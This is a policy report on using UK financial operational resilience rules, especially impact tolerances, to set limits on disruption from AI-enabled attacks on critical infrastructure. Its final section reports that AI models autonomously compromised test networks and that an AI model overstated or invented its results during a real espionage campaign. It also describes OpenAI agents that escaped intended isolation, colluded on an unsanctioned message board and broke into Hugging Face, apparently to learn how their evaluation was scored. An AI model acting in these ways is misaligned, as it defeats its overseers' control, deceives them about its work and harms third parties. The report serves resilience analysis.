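# Using financial operational resilience rules to set societal tolerances for AI-enabled attacks

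## Where operational resilience rules came from and what they ask

Operational resilience is the ability of a firm or a whole sector to prevent, adapt to, respond to, recover from and learn from disruption. Since 2018 financial regulators, first in the United Kingdom, have turned this idea into rules. A bank or insurer must identify the services whose loss would do serious harm, set a limit on how long each can be disrupted before that harm occurs, called an impact tolerance, and show that it can stay within the limit in a severe but plausible event. Regulators had IT failures, cyberattacks and failing suppliers in mind, but a firm's limit is the same whatever causes the disruption.

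That last feature is why the rules are worth considering for attacks by AI. An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which AI does a substantial part of the work, whoever directs it. An autonomous AI attacker is an AI system that carries out many steps of an attack with little or no human direction. One has already attacked a company. According to Risk and Resilience Hub's *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* (2026), an article on business impact analysis (BIA), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026 that a system of AI agents had run an entire intrusion into part of its infrastructure, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that the agents were its own.

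The likely targets include critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot safely do without, such as power, water, telecoms, health care and payments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes food, transport and public administration. The rules described here cover only one of these sectors, finance.

### From preventing failure to assuming it

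Before 2018, bank regulators dealt with operational problems mainly by asking firms to make failures less likely and requiring them to hold capital to absorb any losses. Capital can cover a loss, but it does not restore a failed payment system. The Bank of England's *Building the UK financial sector's operational resilience* (2018) based a new approach on this objection. The Bank issued the discussion paper jointly with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), its arm for supervising banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers and markets.

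The three authorities wanted boards to assume that individual systems and processes would fail, and to put more effort into back-up plans and recovery. They reasoned that no firm can prevent every risk from materialising, and that firms often discover what a service depends on only after something breaks. They also wanted boards to think about services before systems. A bank that chose which computers to replace by their age, failure record or upgrade cost could spend heavily and still leave customers unable to pay their bills.

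The authorities also argued that a firm that considers only its own interests will probably choose too little resilience, because a disruption it regards as a manageable risk may still harm its customers or the wider system. Outages that year at the bank TSB and in the Visa card network had shown how much customers could suffer from disruptions that did not threaten the system as a whole.

Under international principles, operators of clearing houses and payment systems were already expected to aim to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption. Before the Bank turned to individual firms, its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which is responsible for the stability of the whole UK financial system, announced in June 2018 that it would set a limit on disruption to vital services such as payments. The FPC had cyberattacks specifically in mind, and it would set the limit at the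 point where disruption began to cause material economic harm.

### The UK timetable

The authorities consulted on draft rules in December 2019 and gave respondents six more months when the Covid-19 pandemic began. In March 2021 they published final rules and a joint summary, the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), which set two deadlines. By 31 March 2022 each firm had to identify its important business services, set a tolerance for each, and do enough mapping and testing to find its weak points. By 31 March 2025 it had to be able to stay within those tolerances. Some respondents had objected that repairs can take significantly longer than three years, but the authorities kept the final date and left firms to propose to their supervisors a reasonable time within it.

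Both deadlines have passed, and the duty is now ongoing. The FCA's list of covered firms includes banks, building societies, insurers, exchanges, payment and e-money firms and, more recently, some cryptoasset firms. In March 2026 the FCA added requirements to report operational incidents and to notify it of third-party arrangements. These take effect on 18 March 2027.

### One pass through the cycle

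Suppose a retail bank is listing its important business services and begins with outgoing payments, which its customers use to pay rent, wages and suppliers. Outgoing payments qualify because identifiable people outside the bank use them and losing them could do serious harm. The bank's own payroll office does not qualify, however much the bank needs it. In the supervisory statement that explains its rules, the PRA treats such internal functions as things an important service may depend on, and it expects the list of services to stay fairly short.

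The bank then sets the tolerance. Staff suppose that payments have stopped, without yet asking why, and consider what would follow after an hour, half a day, a day and two days. They conclude that beyond one day some households and small businesses would suffer harm that the bank could not put right, so they propose a limit of 24 hours.

The bank then maps the service by documenting the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind it. These include the payment software, the staff who run it, the fraud check that every payment must clear, a cloud supplier and the link to the national payment network. The map must cover suppliers' parts as well as the bank's own, and the bank remains responsible if a supplier fails.

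Using the map, the bank chooses severe but plausible scenarios. In one, an intruder encrypts the payment software and every backup connected to it on the day salaries go out. The bank rehearses the rebuild in a simulation and needs 40 hours, 16 more than its own limit. The result stands even if the bank's defences would probably have kept the intruder out, because the PRA wants these tests to concentrate on response and recovery. Restarting quickly with corrupted account balances would also fail the test, because a service that runs on data nobody can trust is outside its tolerance.

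To fix the problem, the bank buys a backup separate from its main network, drills its engineers, and tests again until it can rebuild within 24 hours. The PRA expects prompt action and is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as an excuse, but it concedes that rapid technological change may temporarily prevent a firm from meeting a tolerance. That concession could matter a good deal if attackers improve faster than firms can rebuild. Finally, the bank writes a self-assessment that records its services, limits, maps, tests and remaining weaknesses, and the board approves it. The bank must review its services and maps at least once a year.

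### How other regimes compare

Regulators elsewhere have adopted parts of this scheme, but they differ on whether a firm must commit to a limit or mainly run good controls.

| Regime | Status | Tolerance or controls |
|---|---|---|
| UK rules (final 2021, fully in force 2025) | Binding | Tolerance: a time limit for each important business service |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (applies since 2025) | Binding | Mainly controls on technology risk, testing, incident reporting and suppliers |
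| Australia's CPS 230 (in force since 2025) | Binding | Tolerance: limits on time and data loss, and minimum service levels, for each critical operation |
| Basel Committee principles (2021) | Guidance | Tolerance for disruption to critical operations |
| US agencies' sound practices (2020) | Guidance, largest banks only | Tolerance stated by the board, within existing controls |

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes the EU's act as a discipline parallel to the UK rules. The two overlap, but the act consists mainly of duties on information and communication technology. Its closest equivalent to a UK-style limit is a duty to analyse the firm's impact tolerance for technology disruptions as part of a wider strategy, alongside recovery-time targets for each function. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's CPS 230 is closer to the UK model because it requires firms to set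 a maximum period of disruption for every critical operation.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision and is hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), published its principles in March 2021. UK officials had a large hand in drafting them, but the Basel tolerance differs from the UK one in ways that matter for AI attacks. BIS's *Principles for operational resilience* summarises the tolerance as the amount of disruption a bank would accept across a set of severe but plausible scenarios. The level therefore depends on what the bank is willing to accept, whereas a UK firm must set it at the point where further disruption would endanger its customers, the firm itself or financial stability. The Basel definition also depends on the scenarios, while UK firms set the limit first and use scenarios only to test it. A limit based on chosen scenarios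 would need revising whenever attackers learned something new, so the UK version is the better one to borrow.

The US paper applies to domestic banks with more than $250 billion in assets, and to some above $100 billion with other risk characteristics. Its practices include having the board state a tolerance for disruption, according to a summary by the consultancy Protiviti (2020). But the FDIC (2020), the deposit insurer and one of the three agencies that issued the paper, said the paper did not revise existing rules or guidance, so a bank that never stated a tolerance would not break any new rule.

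### A limit that does not depend on the attack

The part of the UK regime that could apply outside finance is its order of work, in which firms first decide how much disruption people can bear and then find out whether they can restore the service in time. The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when they set a tolerance. The same reasoning applies to water. If a hospital can safely go without clean water for only a few hours, that limit is the same whether a storm, a careless engineer or an AI system stopped the pumps. A government could therefore set the limit without forecasting what AI attackers will be able to do, which nobody can do with much confidence. In this report, a societal tolerance is a limit of this kind that covers a whole population and applies whichever provider fails. The term has no legal standing.

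A firm sets its limit on disruption regardless of the cause, but testing that limit requires someone to judge which attacks are plausible. In 2018 the Bank of England could draw on past economic data for its financial stress tests but had no comparable history for cyber incidents. Its Financial Policy Committee therefore planned to rely on the judgement of experts such as the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's technical authority on cyber security. There is even less history to draw on for autonomous AI attackers.

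The UK tolerance also applies to each disruption separately, regardless of how often disruptions occur. That is reasonable for rare accidents, but an AI system could attack the same water company every week at little cost. The company might recover within its limit each time while its customers went without water for a large part of the year.

The third difficulty is that the financial rules assume working infrastructure. The PRA accepts that some firms will miss their tolerances if power, transport or telecommunications are unavailable. That allowance is reasonable for a bank. If a government extended the regime to the power company, it would have to remove this allowance, or the new limits would excuse the failures they were meant to cover.

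### Where the idea sits in work on societal resilience

AI safety researchers came to resilience by another route, starting from the observation that safeguards on AI models may fail and asking what would limit the damage. Bengio and colleagues group the possible measures by whether they help resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt so that the next one does less harm. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, their examples of resisting are multi-factor authentication and regular vulnerability assessments. Absorbing an attack involves dividing networks so that operators can isolate infected systems while backup infrastructure keeps critical operations going. Recovery involves restoring systems from offline backups, and adaptation involves incident reporting and incentives for better security. These functions closely match the UK definition of operational resilience, but the scheme sets no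 numerical limits. An operator could keep offline backups, as recommended, and still need three weeks to restore the service from them, whereas an impact tolerance would put a figure on how much disruption is acceptable.

Bengio and colleagues note that some resilience measures, such as incident response protocols, are fairly mature, but there is little evidence of how well most would work against harms from AI. They describe how New York's airports resumed operations relatively quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights kept running late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. An airport could have met its own recovery limit while its passengers still had no reliable service, which is a reason to attach the limit to the service and not to each provider. Bengio and colleagues also argue that individual organisations tend to underinvest in resilience because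 its benefits spread so widely. UK regulators had used much the same argument about banks.

Two other works come close to the idea without reaching it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying and assessing AI risks, identifying responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. The UK regime is also a cycle, but its first step is to ask what harm a service's users would suffer, without forecasting AI risks. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) uses indicators to track the capacities thought to make a society resilient. These capacities are inputs, while a tolerance is a test of outcomes that a country with strong institutions and skilled engineers might still fail.

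Nobody appears to have proposed in print that impact tolerances be applied to AI-enabled attacks on power, water, telecoms and health care. Shelby comes nearest, arguing that firms should extend impact tolerances to the AI systems they depend on and add a threshold for correctness, because a model can give worse and worse answers without going offline. But Shelby writes about regulated firms and covers AI as an attacker only in outline. In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury warned that the cyber capabilities of leading AI models already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, and told firms to plan for AI-driven attacks in line with the existing operational resilience rules. They added no new expectations and addressed only the financial sector. Applying tolerances to the other sectors is therefore an inference from these separate pieces of work.

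## How a firm chooses its important services and sets tolerances

A time limit on disruption protects people only if it covers the right service and is the right length. UK firms choose both the service and the limit themselves. The PRA explains how banks and insurers should do this in its supervisory statement SS1/21, and the FCA has parallel rules for a wider range of firms.

### Choosing the services

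Under SS1/21, an important business service must deliver a specific outcome to an outside user, which may be a household, a company, another bank or a regulator. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021), the policy statement that accompanied its final rules, explains that a firm need not know its users by name, as long as it can tell which of its customers rely on the service.

Losing the service must also threaten serious harm. The PRA considers harm to the firm, which could lose money, its reputation or its good standing with regulators. For insurers, it adds harm to policyholders, which depends on how much the insured risk matters to them and whether they could buy similar cover elsewhere. It also considers whether an outage could endanger financial stability by holding back the wider economy or spreading to other institutions, particularly those that run critical infrastructure.

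The PRA originally wanted every firm to consider financial stability. Several firms replied that they would struggle to find suitable measures, so the Bank of England's final policy confined the duty to banks that it classes as systemically important and to insurers with more than £15 billion in yearly premiums or £75 billion in reserves for claims. This limit is reasonable if one small bank fails alone, but less so if an attacker stops fifty small banks at once through the same software. The FCA still asks its firms to consider risks to the financial system, but each firm looks only at its own outage.

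Ten respondents asked about the exclusion of internal functions such as payroll. The PRA answered that including them would widen the policy and could distract from the services that outsiders depend on. The policy can still cover part of an internal function. For example, if a bank cannot execute a trade until its risk managers clear it, the PRA expects the clearance step to be resilient, but not the rest of the risk department.

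Firms also have to decide how finely to divide their services. Under the PRA's guide, a firm should be able to set and test a limit for each service, and its board should be able to make spending decisions about it. The FCA considers "mortgages" too broad to be one service, and treats online access to a mortgage account and mortgage banking by telephone as two separate services. A bank can also divide its services too finely. The PRA suggests that a bank whose customers could get cash without its cash machines may do better to name the service "access to cash".

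The first lists that banks sent the PRA, in March 2022, divided the same activity in very different ways. David Bailey, who then led the PRA's supervision of UK banks and building societies, described the results in a speech that spring. Some banks had listed all payments as one service. Others had separate entries for Bacs (batches of wages and bills), CHAPS (high-value same-day payments) and Faster Payments (near-instant transfers). Banks that defined their services broadly also set more generic limits.

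An official list would have prevented this, but the PRA declined to write one. The same service may be vital at one firm and marginal at another, and the PRA feared that a fixed list would miss services not yet invented. It gives examples, such as annuity payments by a life insurer and cash withdrawals at a retail bank, but requires only that every firm name at least one important service.

The FCA reported in May 2024 that a few outliers had used this freedom to exclude services, reasoning that competitors could look after their customers during an outage. A firm may consider whether customers have alternatives, but the FCA does not accept this as sufficient by itself, and the PRA tells firms generally not to assume that others will step in. That assumption would be particularly unsafe if an attacker could hit several firms in the same week.

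### Finding the limit

To set each tolerance, staff imagine longer and longer outages, as the retail bank did for its payments. If they conclude that five days without the service would put UK financial stability at risk, the limit has to fall within five days.

The Bank of England's 2019 consultation gave examples of how firms might set their limits. A new bank offering only current accounts might judge that, after four days without accurate balances, customers would withdraw their money or investors would stop funding it. Its limit must then be specific and shorter than four days, such as 84 hours. An insurer might find that two days without annuity payments would leave vulnerable customers unable to buy basic goods, and choose 36 hours. A large bank that sends CHAPS payments for smaller institutions might set its limit at the end of the business day, because a longer outage could stop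 house purchases and foreign exchange payments.

The PRA's figure allows customers to go three and a half days without seeing their bank balance. It is this long because it concerns the bank's survival, and customers' difficulties count only if they end up harming the bank. The FCA instead considers when the outage begins to cause "intolerable harm" to customers, or to put the financial system or orderly markets at risk.

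The FCA chose not to define intolerable harm because it expects the meaning to vary between firms and sectors. It does say that the harm must be much worse than inconvenience and hard for customers to recover from. A firm causes intolerable harm if it cannot put a client back in the correct financial position, or if the client suffers serious effects that money cannot remedy. If the firm can put things right so that nobody feels ill effects in the medium or long term, the harm is tolerable.

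Two of the FCA's fictional firms show how much a firm's tolerance depends on what customers can do during a disruption. One is an e-money company with more than eight million retail customers, who can reach their accounts only through its app. Some have no card, so they cannot get their money if the app fails, and the company sets its limit at two hours. The other firm handles motor insurance claims. Its customers may have to wait for a courtesy car, and the firm sets its limit at two days.

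Every limit must include a measure of time, either a period such as 24 hours or a deadline such as the end of the day. Some respondents argued that time is a poor measure for certain services, but the regulators kept it because it makes firms plan for continuity and lets supervisors compare firms. Firms can add other measures, such as the number or value of interrupted transactions, or the share of normal capacity they must maintain. These matter when an attack slows a service without stopping it. For example, a limit that covered only complete outages would not apply to a bank that still processes one payment in ten.

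A tolerance measured in time, as the FCA's rule requires, can be hard to set. The FCA's third fictional firm, an asset manager, cannot identify one overall tolerance for generating its trading orders. It falls back on existing thresholds elsewhere in the business, including £30 million for payouts on trading errors, which is not a measure of time. Real firms with complicated services have probably struggled too, since the FCA could not produce a clean example for a fictional firm.

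The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, the handbook chapter that contains the rules, tells firms to allow for changes in demand through the day and the year and to set a limit that holds at the peak. The peak figure is the right one to use because an attacker can wait for payday, whereas accidents can also happen on quiet days.

### Two limits for one service

Banks and insurers regulated by both the PRA and the FCA may need two tolerances for the same service, one for each regulator's objectives. Twenty-five respondents told the PRA that this would be burdensome or impractical. The PRA replied that its legal objectives differ from the FCA's, and that a firm may set both tolerances at the same point if it can justify doing so. A service whose loss would harm customers without endangering the firm needs only the FCA tolerance.

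SS1/21 illustrates the difference with a custodian, a firm that keeps securities safe for investors. After six hours of disruption its customers cannot settle their trades, and the custodian judges that they may be harmed. After eight hours the damage to its reputation threatens the custodian itself. It finds weaknesses in its systems and invests enough to recover within six hours, which also satisfies the eight-hour limit.

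The PRA accepts this approach if the firm can show that it considered the PRA's objectives, that its recovery plans would also work over the longer period, and that it designed its tests with the longer limit in mind. A firm that thinks only about the shorter limit may consider too narrow a range of events. The custodian, for example, could rehearse many failures that its engineers can fix in six hours without planning for one that lasts longer. The PRA also doesn't assume that customers always suffer before the firm does. Lyndon Nelson, then one of its most senior officials, said in a Bank of England speech that the disruptions that threaten a firm may differ from those that harm its customers.

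### A worked example

The retail bank with a 24-hour limit on outgoing payments might have reached that figure as follows (all numbers are illustrative). Staff suppose that payments stop at midnight, at the start of the year's busiest payday, while customers can still use their cards.

| Time without payments | Effect on customers | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Delay and complaints, no lasting loss | Busy phone lines |
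| 12 hours | Late bills, with fees that the bank can refund | £2 million in compensation |
| 24 hours | Wages a day late; after this point some house purchases collapse and some small firms fail to pay staff | Damage that compensation cannot fully repair |
| 48 hours | Many households short of money for essentials | Customers move their salaries elsewhere and lenders hesitate |

After four hours the customers are inconvenienced, and after 12 they have suffered harm that the bank can put right. Some of the harm is permanent after 24 hours, so the bank sets its FCA limit there. Its own survival is in doubt by 48 hours, so it sets its PRA limit at 42 hours to leave a margin. It is not systemically important, so the PRA does not require it to consider financial stability. Customers might manage for 36 hours on an ordinary Tuesday, but the bank uses the 24-hour payday figure.

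The bank also has to decide how quickly each supporting system must come back, usually by setting a recovery time objective, the longest the system should take to return. In its 2024 observations the FCA warned firms not to confuse this with the tolerance, because firms usually still have work to process after the systems return. Suppose that 900,000 payments are due at midnight and the bank can send 150,000 an hour, so clearing the queue takes six hours. If the bank also wants a two-hour margin, the whole payment chain must be running again by hour 16.

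| Step | Hours allowed | Finished by hour |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the outage and decide to rebuild | 2 | 2 |
| Internal network and staff log-ins | 3 | 5 |
| Account ledger, including a check of balances | 6 | 11 |
| Payment software and fraud check, side by side | 3 | 14 |
| Link to the national payment network | 2 | 16 |
| Send the waiting payments | 6 | 22 |
| Margin for error | 2 | 24 |

No single system can take anything close to 24 hours to restore. If a manager applied the 24-hour tolerance to the ledger alone and bought a backup that took 20 hours to restore, the last payment would leave at hour 36. The bank would also miss the tolerance if every system returned on time but the payment software ran at half its usual rate, because the queue would take twelve hours to clear and the bank would finish at hour 28, four hours late. In the rehearsal, this bank took 40 hours to rebuild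 its software, and the six more hours needed to clear the queue would have taken it past the 42-hour limit that protects the bank itself.

The PRA expects firms to consider related services together, particularly those that share resources. Card purchases use the same ledger, but the bank has set them a tighter limit of 12 hours because customers who cannot use their cards may be unable to buy food. If the card system needs three hours to reconnect after the ledger returns, the ledger must be back by hour 9 instead of hour 11, and its allowance falls from six hours to four. A shared system therefore has to meet the strictest deadline among the services that use it. Restoring cards on time also supports the 24-hour limit for payments, which was set on the assumption that cards would be working. If an attack stopped both services and the cards stayed down, serious harm would begin well before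 hour 24.

The ledger also needs a recovery point objective, which is the maximum amount of recent data the bank can accept losing. If the bank copied its ledger only once a night, it could restore the system on time and still lose most of a day's transactions. It might instead copy the ledger every fifteen minutes and keep the copies where an intruder on its main network cannot reach them.

### Cause, probability and frequency

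The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause, probability and frequency of disruption when they set tolerances. Users can usually manage without a service for the same time whatever stopped it, as with the hospital's water, but the cause matters when it also removes their alternatives. Customers of a single bank with a faulty server can borrow from a friend or use an account elsewhere, but if an attacker stops several banks, many customers lose those options and serious harm comes sooner. The PRA largely deals with this by asking firms to judge the effects of an outage before any mitigation. A bank that follows this advice strictly has already assumed that its customers have no alternatives. If it has instead assumed that they can use its competitors, its limit will be about right for an isolated failure but too long for an attack on several banks.

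Firms must also ignore probability when they set an impact tolerance, because they have to assume that the disruption has happened. The tolerance therefore stays the same however unlikely the event. Under the older idea of risk appetite, which is the amount of risk that a firm will accept in pursuit of its own objectives, a firm can accept a very damaging event if it is unlikely enough.

One respondent to the consultation wanted general insurers to consider events with a frequency closer to one in 200 years, arguing that operational disruption would not threaten insurers' survival. The PRA answered that insurers can suffer cyberattacks too and should know which services to restore first, and how fast.

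The third exclusion is frequency. A tolerance doesn't count how often disruptions happen, so a firm gets its full allowance for each one. The Bank of England explained in its consultation that a tolerance is meant to identify how quickly a firm should restore a service after a disruption, and a yearly total would make that less clear. A bank allowed two days of disruption a year could use them all in one outage or spread them over twenty, so its engineers would not know how quickly they had to rebuild.

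When some respondents asked the FCA what to do about several disruptions within a short time, it acknowledged that these happen but told firms to keep setting their limits for a single disruption. Like the water company under weekly attack, a bank could lose payments for 23 hours every week, or about 50 days a year, without once exceeding a 24-hour limit. The FCA does require firms to learn from each disruption and fix the weaknesses they find, which should stop an accident from recurring every week. This would work less well against an attacker who finds a different way in each time, so a second limit on total downtime would be a natural addition.

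### When a running service counts as failed

The retail bank would have failed its test if it had restarted with corrupted balances. This is an integrity failure, in which a service still runs but nobody can trust its data. SS1/21 expects firms to test their recovery from integrity failures as well as from outages, because a bank that sends payments on time to the wrong accounts meets the deadline but still harms the people the deadline is meant to protect.

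A firm may therefore be right to stay offline past its limit. The PRA recognises that continuing a service can do more damage than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot be sure its data are correct, and it does not want a tolerance to force firms into inappropriate actions. The FCA likewise accepts that a firm may need to stay offline if resuming its service could spread a computer virus, and it would not count such a restart as staying within tolerance. It allows a firm to bring back a degraded service if this is safe and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of waiting. A firm that misses its limit for any of these reasons still has to tell the FCA.

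In the example, suppose the bank has its systems running at hour 20 but finds 300 account balances that do not match its separate records. If it starts sending payments, it may meet its limit but pay out money that customers do not have. It could instead freeze the 300 accounts and release everyone else's payments, but only if it has good reason to think the errors are limited to those accounts. An intruder who tampered with 300 balances may have tampered with more, so the engineers need independent records to check against as well as a fast restart.

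A time limit alone is also inadequate for integrity failures. Users notice an outage within minutes, but weeks may pass before anyone notices that an intruder has changed records. A firm that measures from when the data went wrong may exceed a 24-hour tolerance long before it discovers the problem, while one that measures from discovery can report a quick recovery after weeks of harm. Neither method measures how many records were wrong or how badly, so to cover integrity failures, a firm needs a further measure, such as the largest number of incorrect payments it could trace and reverse.

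### Who chooses the number

The regulators left the limit to each firm for several reasons. They supervise businesses ranging from small payment companies to global insurers, and similar services may have very different users. The FCA considers firms best placed to know when an outage would cause intolerable harm. The PRA adds that directors who have to make the judgement themselves will make better decisions as they build resilience. When three respondents raised the idea of industry-wide tolerances, the PRA said that common standards might emerge over time but it expected firms to take responsibility for their own business.

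JWG's *UK banks show emerging operational resilience understanding, senior regulator urges more sophistication* quotes Nelson describing "an avalanche of requests for detailed guidance" from firms, including questions about how many services they should name. He asked them to pause and reflect. Some firms worked out methods together. The Investment Association (2021), which represents UK asset managers, formed a working group with the consultancy PwC and proposed its own way of setting tolerances and thinking about intolerable harm.

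A firm has a financial interest in setting a long limit. A bank that allows itself 48 hours can use cheaper backups than one that allows itself 24, and the regulators argued in 2018 that firms left alone would choose too little resilience. They therefore make firms justify each limit in writing and have supervisors compare the results. This can work where many firms offer the same service, but it would work less well for a water company that is the only supplier in its region.

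The first comparison of banks' limits found large differences. Banks that listed CHAPS and Faster Payments separately typically chose 24 hours for customer harm or market integrity. Their limits for their own safety and soundness ran from two days to two weeks, and from 24 hours to two weeks for international payments. Bailey called the overall range for payments "surprisingly wide". Several services had no limit for safety and soundness, and more had none for financial stability. Mackinnon (2022), in *What will operational resilience look like going forward?*, told firms to expect challenging conversations about the differences.

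Some of this variation is legitimate, because a bank with stable deposits can survive an outage longer than one that relies on nervous investors. It is harder to believe that one bank could go seven times as long as another without CHAPS payments before its safety was at risk. The agreement on 24 hours for customers is more encouraging, since it suggests that firms find harm to users easier to judge than harm to themselves. But some banks may have picked 24 hours because it is a round number.

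Two years later the FCA still found that firms had set a wide range of tolerances, with little explanation of when customers would begin to suffer intolerable harm. Most firms had also set their tolerances only as lengths of time. The FCA wanted them to consider other measures, such as the types of customer and transaction affected or the estimated losses, and to plan how to reduce harm when they could not recover in time.

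Setting a limit would still require judgement even with better explanations. The FCA's definition covers intolerable harm to "any one or more" of a firm's clients. A literal reading would tie the limit to the most vulnerable customer, and almost any large bank has someone who would suffer lasting harm if a payment arrived six hours late. The FCA does not ask for separate limits for vulnerable customers, but it expects firms to consider them when setting the single limit and to arrange other help for them during an outage. A board therefore has to decide how many people may suffer lasting harm before it must shorten the limit, and two boards with the same customers could reasonably choose different limits, such as 12 hours and 24 hours.

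The FCA reviewed firms' latest self-assessments a year after the final deadline and reported good progress on all parts of the rules. According to *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*, a summary by the law firm HFW, it praised firms that set explicit thresholds of harm, combined time with other measures, and used tests and real incidents to adjust their tolerances. It also wanted firms to set separate tolerances for customer harm and market integrity, whereas in 2021 it had asked for a single tolerance based on whichever harm would come first. According to *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), by Covington, also a law firm, some firms had not distinguished the point at which a disruption would harm consumers from the point at which it would threaten the market.

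After its review, the PRA made a similar request for more evidence. In a January 2026 letter, the Bank of England's *UK deposit takers 2026 priorities*, it told banks to improve their testing and to consider resilience routinely when they launch products, upgrade IT or outsource work. The FCA recognised in its own 2026 review that many firms would find it hard to stay within their tolerances after a severe cyberattack or a major failure at a supplier. By November the UK regulators had proposed guidance on preparing for and recovering from cyberattacks, according to Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026).

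## What AI attackers change about disruption

A firm can set an impact tolerance without knowing what might stop its service, but to judge whether it would recover in time, it needs some idea of what an attacker could do. During 2026, what attackers could do changed every few months. The evidence comes from controlled tests and a small number of real attacks, which show more about whether AI systems can get into a network than about how long a service would then stay down.

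### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. A model receives a goal and has to reach it alone, planning an attack, linking many steps and recovering when one fails. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range named The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, starts after the intruder has gained access, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Such systems run machinery in places like power stations and water works.

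Before April 2026, no model had finished either range, The Last Ones or Cooling Tower. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten.

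These networks were small and undefended. They contained weaknesses for the models to find, no security staff were watching, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Bank of England relied on these results in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* but cautioned that they did not show that AI could reliably attack well-defended organisations. It also told firms not to assume that this limit would last.

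On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security, and nobody deliberately added a way in. The models had no login details and were told only to gain administrative control of the research systems (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

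OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

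Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but still had no defenders watching for the intrusion or responding to it, so the result does not show whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access or do real damage. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. But AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model with a bigger budget or a human helper might do better.

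For impact tolerances, the missing defenders are the most important gap, because none of these ranges included people trying to restore a service.

Tests on real products also show rapid improvement, with a clearer upper limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class.

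### How fast the ability is growing

AISI tracks growth in models' cyber capabilities by the length of task they can complete, measured as the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the task length models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend.

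These estimates are rough. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the tasks can no longer show the limits of the models' ability. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which makes its estimates of the models' ability too low. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports a similar pace on a wider set of software tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

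If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow nearly sixfold between a UK firm's yearly reviews of its services and maps. Under the older estimate of eight months, it would still almost triple. A firm may therefore learn little by December from a test it designed in January around the best attackers at the time.

The most capable models are closed, so their developers can monitor customers and ban those who misuse them. They can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested in mid-2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, would appear between March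 and June 2027. These dates are an extrapolation, and AISI says the gap may change.

Cost is unlikely to hold attackers back for long. One full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign it had detected that September. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only at a handful of decisions. Claude sometimes overstated or invented its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous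 attacks. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes the campaign as the first large one that AI conducted almost entirely.

The attackers wanted information, so they had no reason to stop anyone's service. A bank whose customer records were stolen this way could stay within every impact tolerance it had set, because tolerances limit disruption and do not cover theft.

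In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated with one another on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

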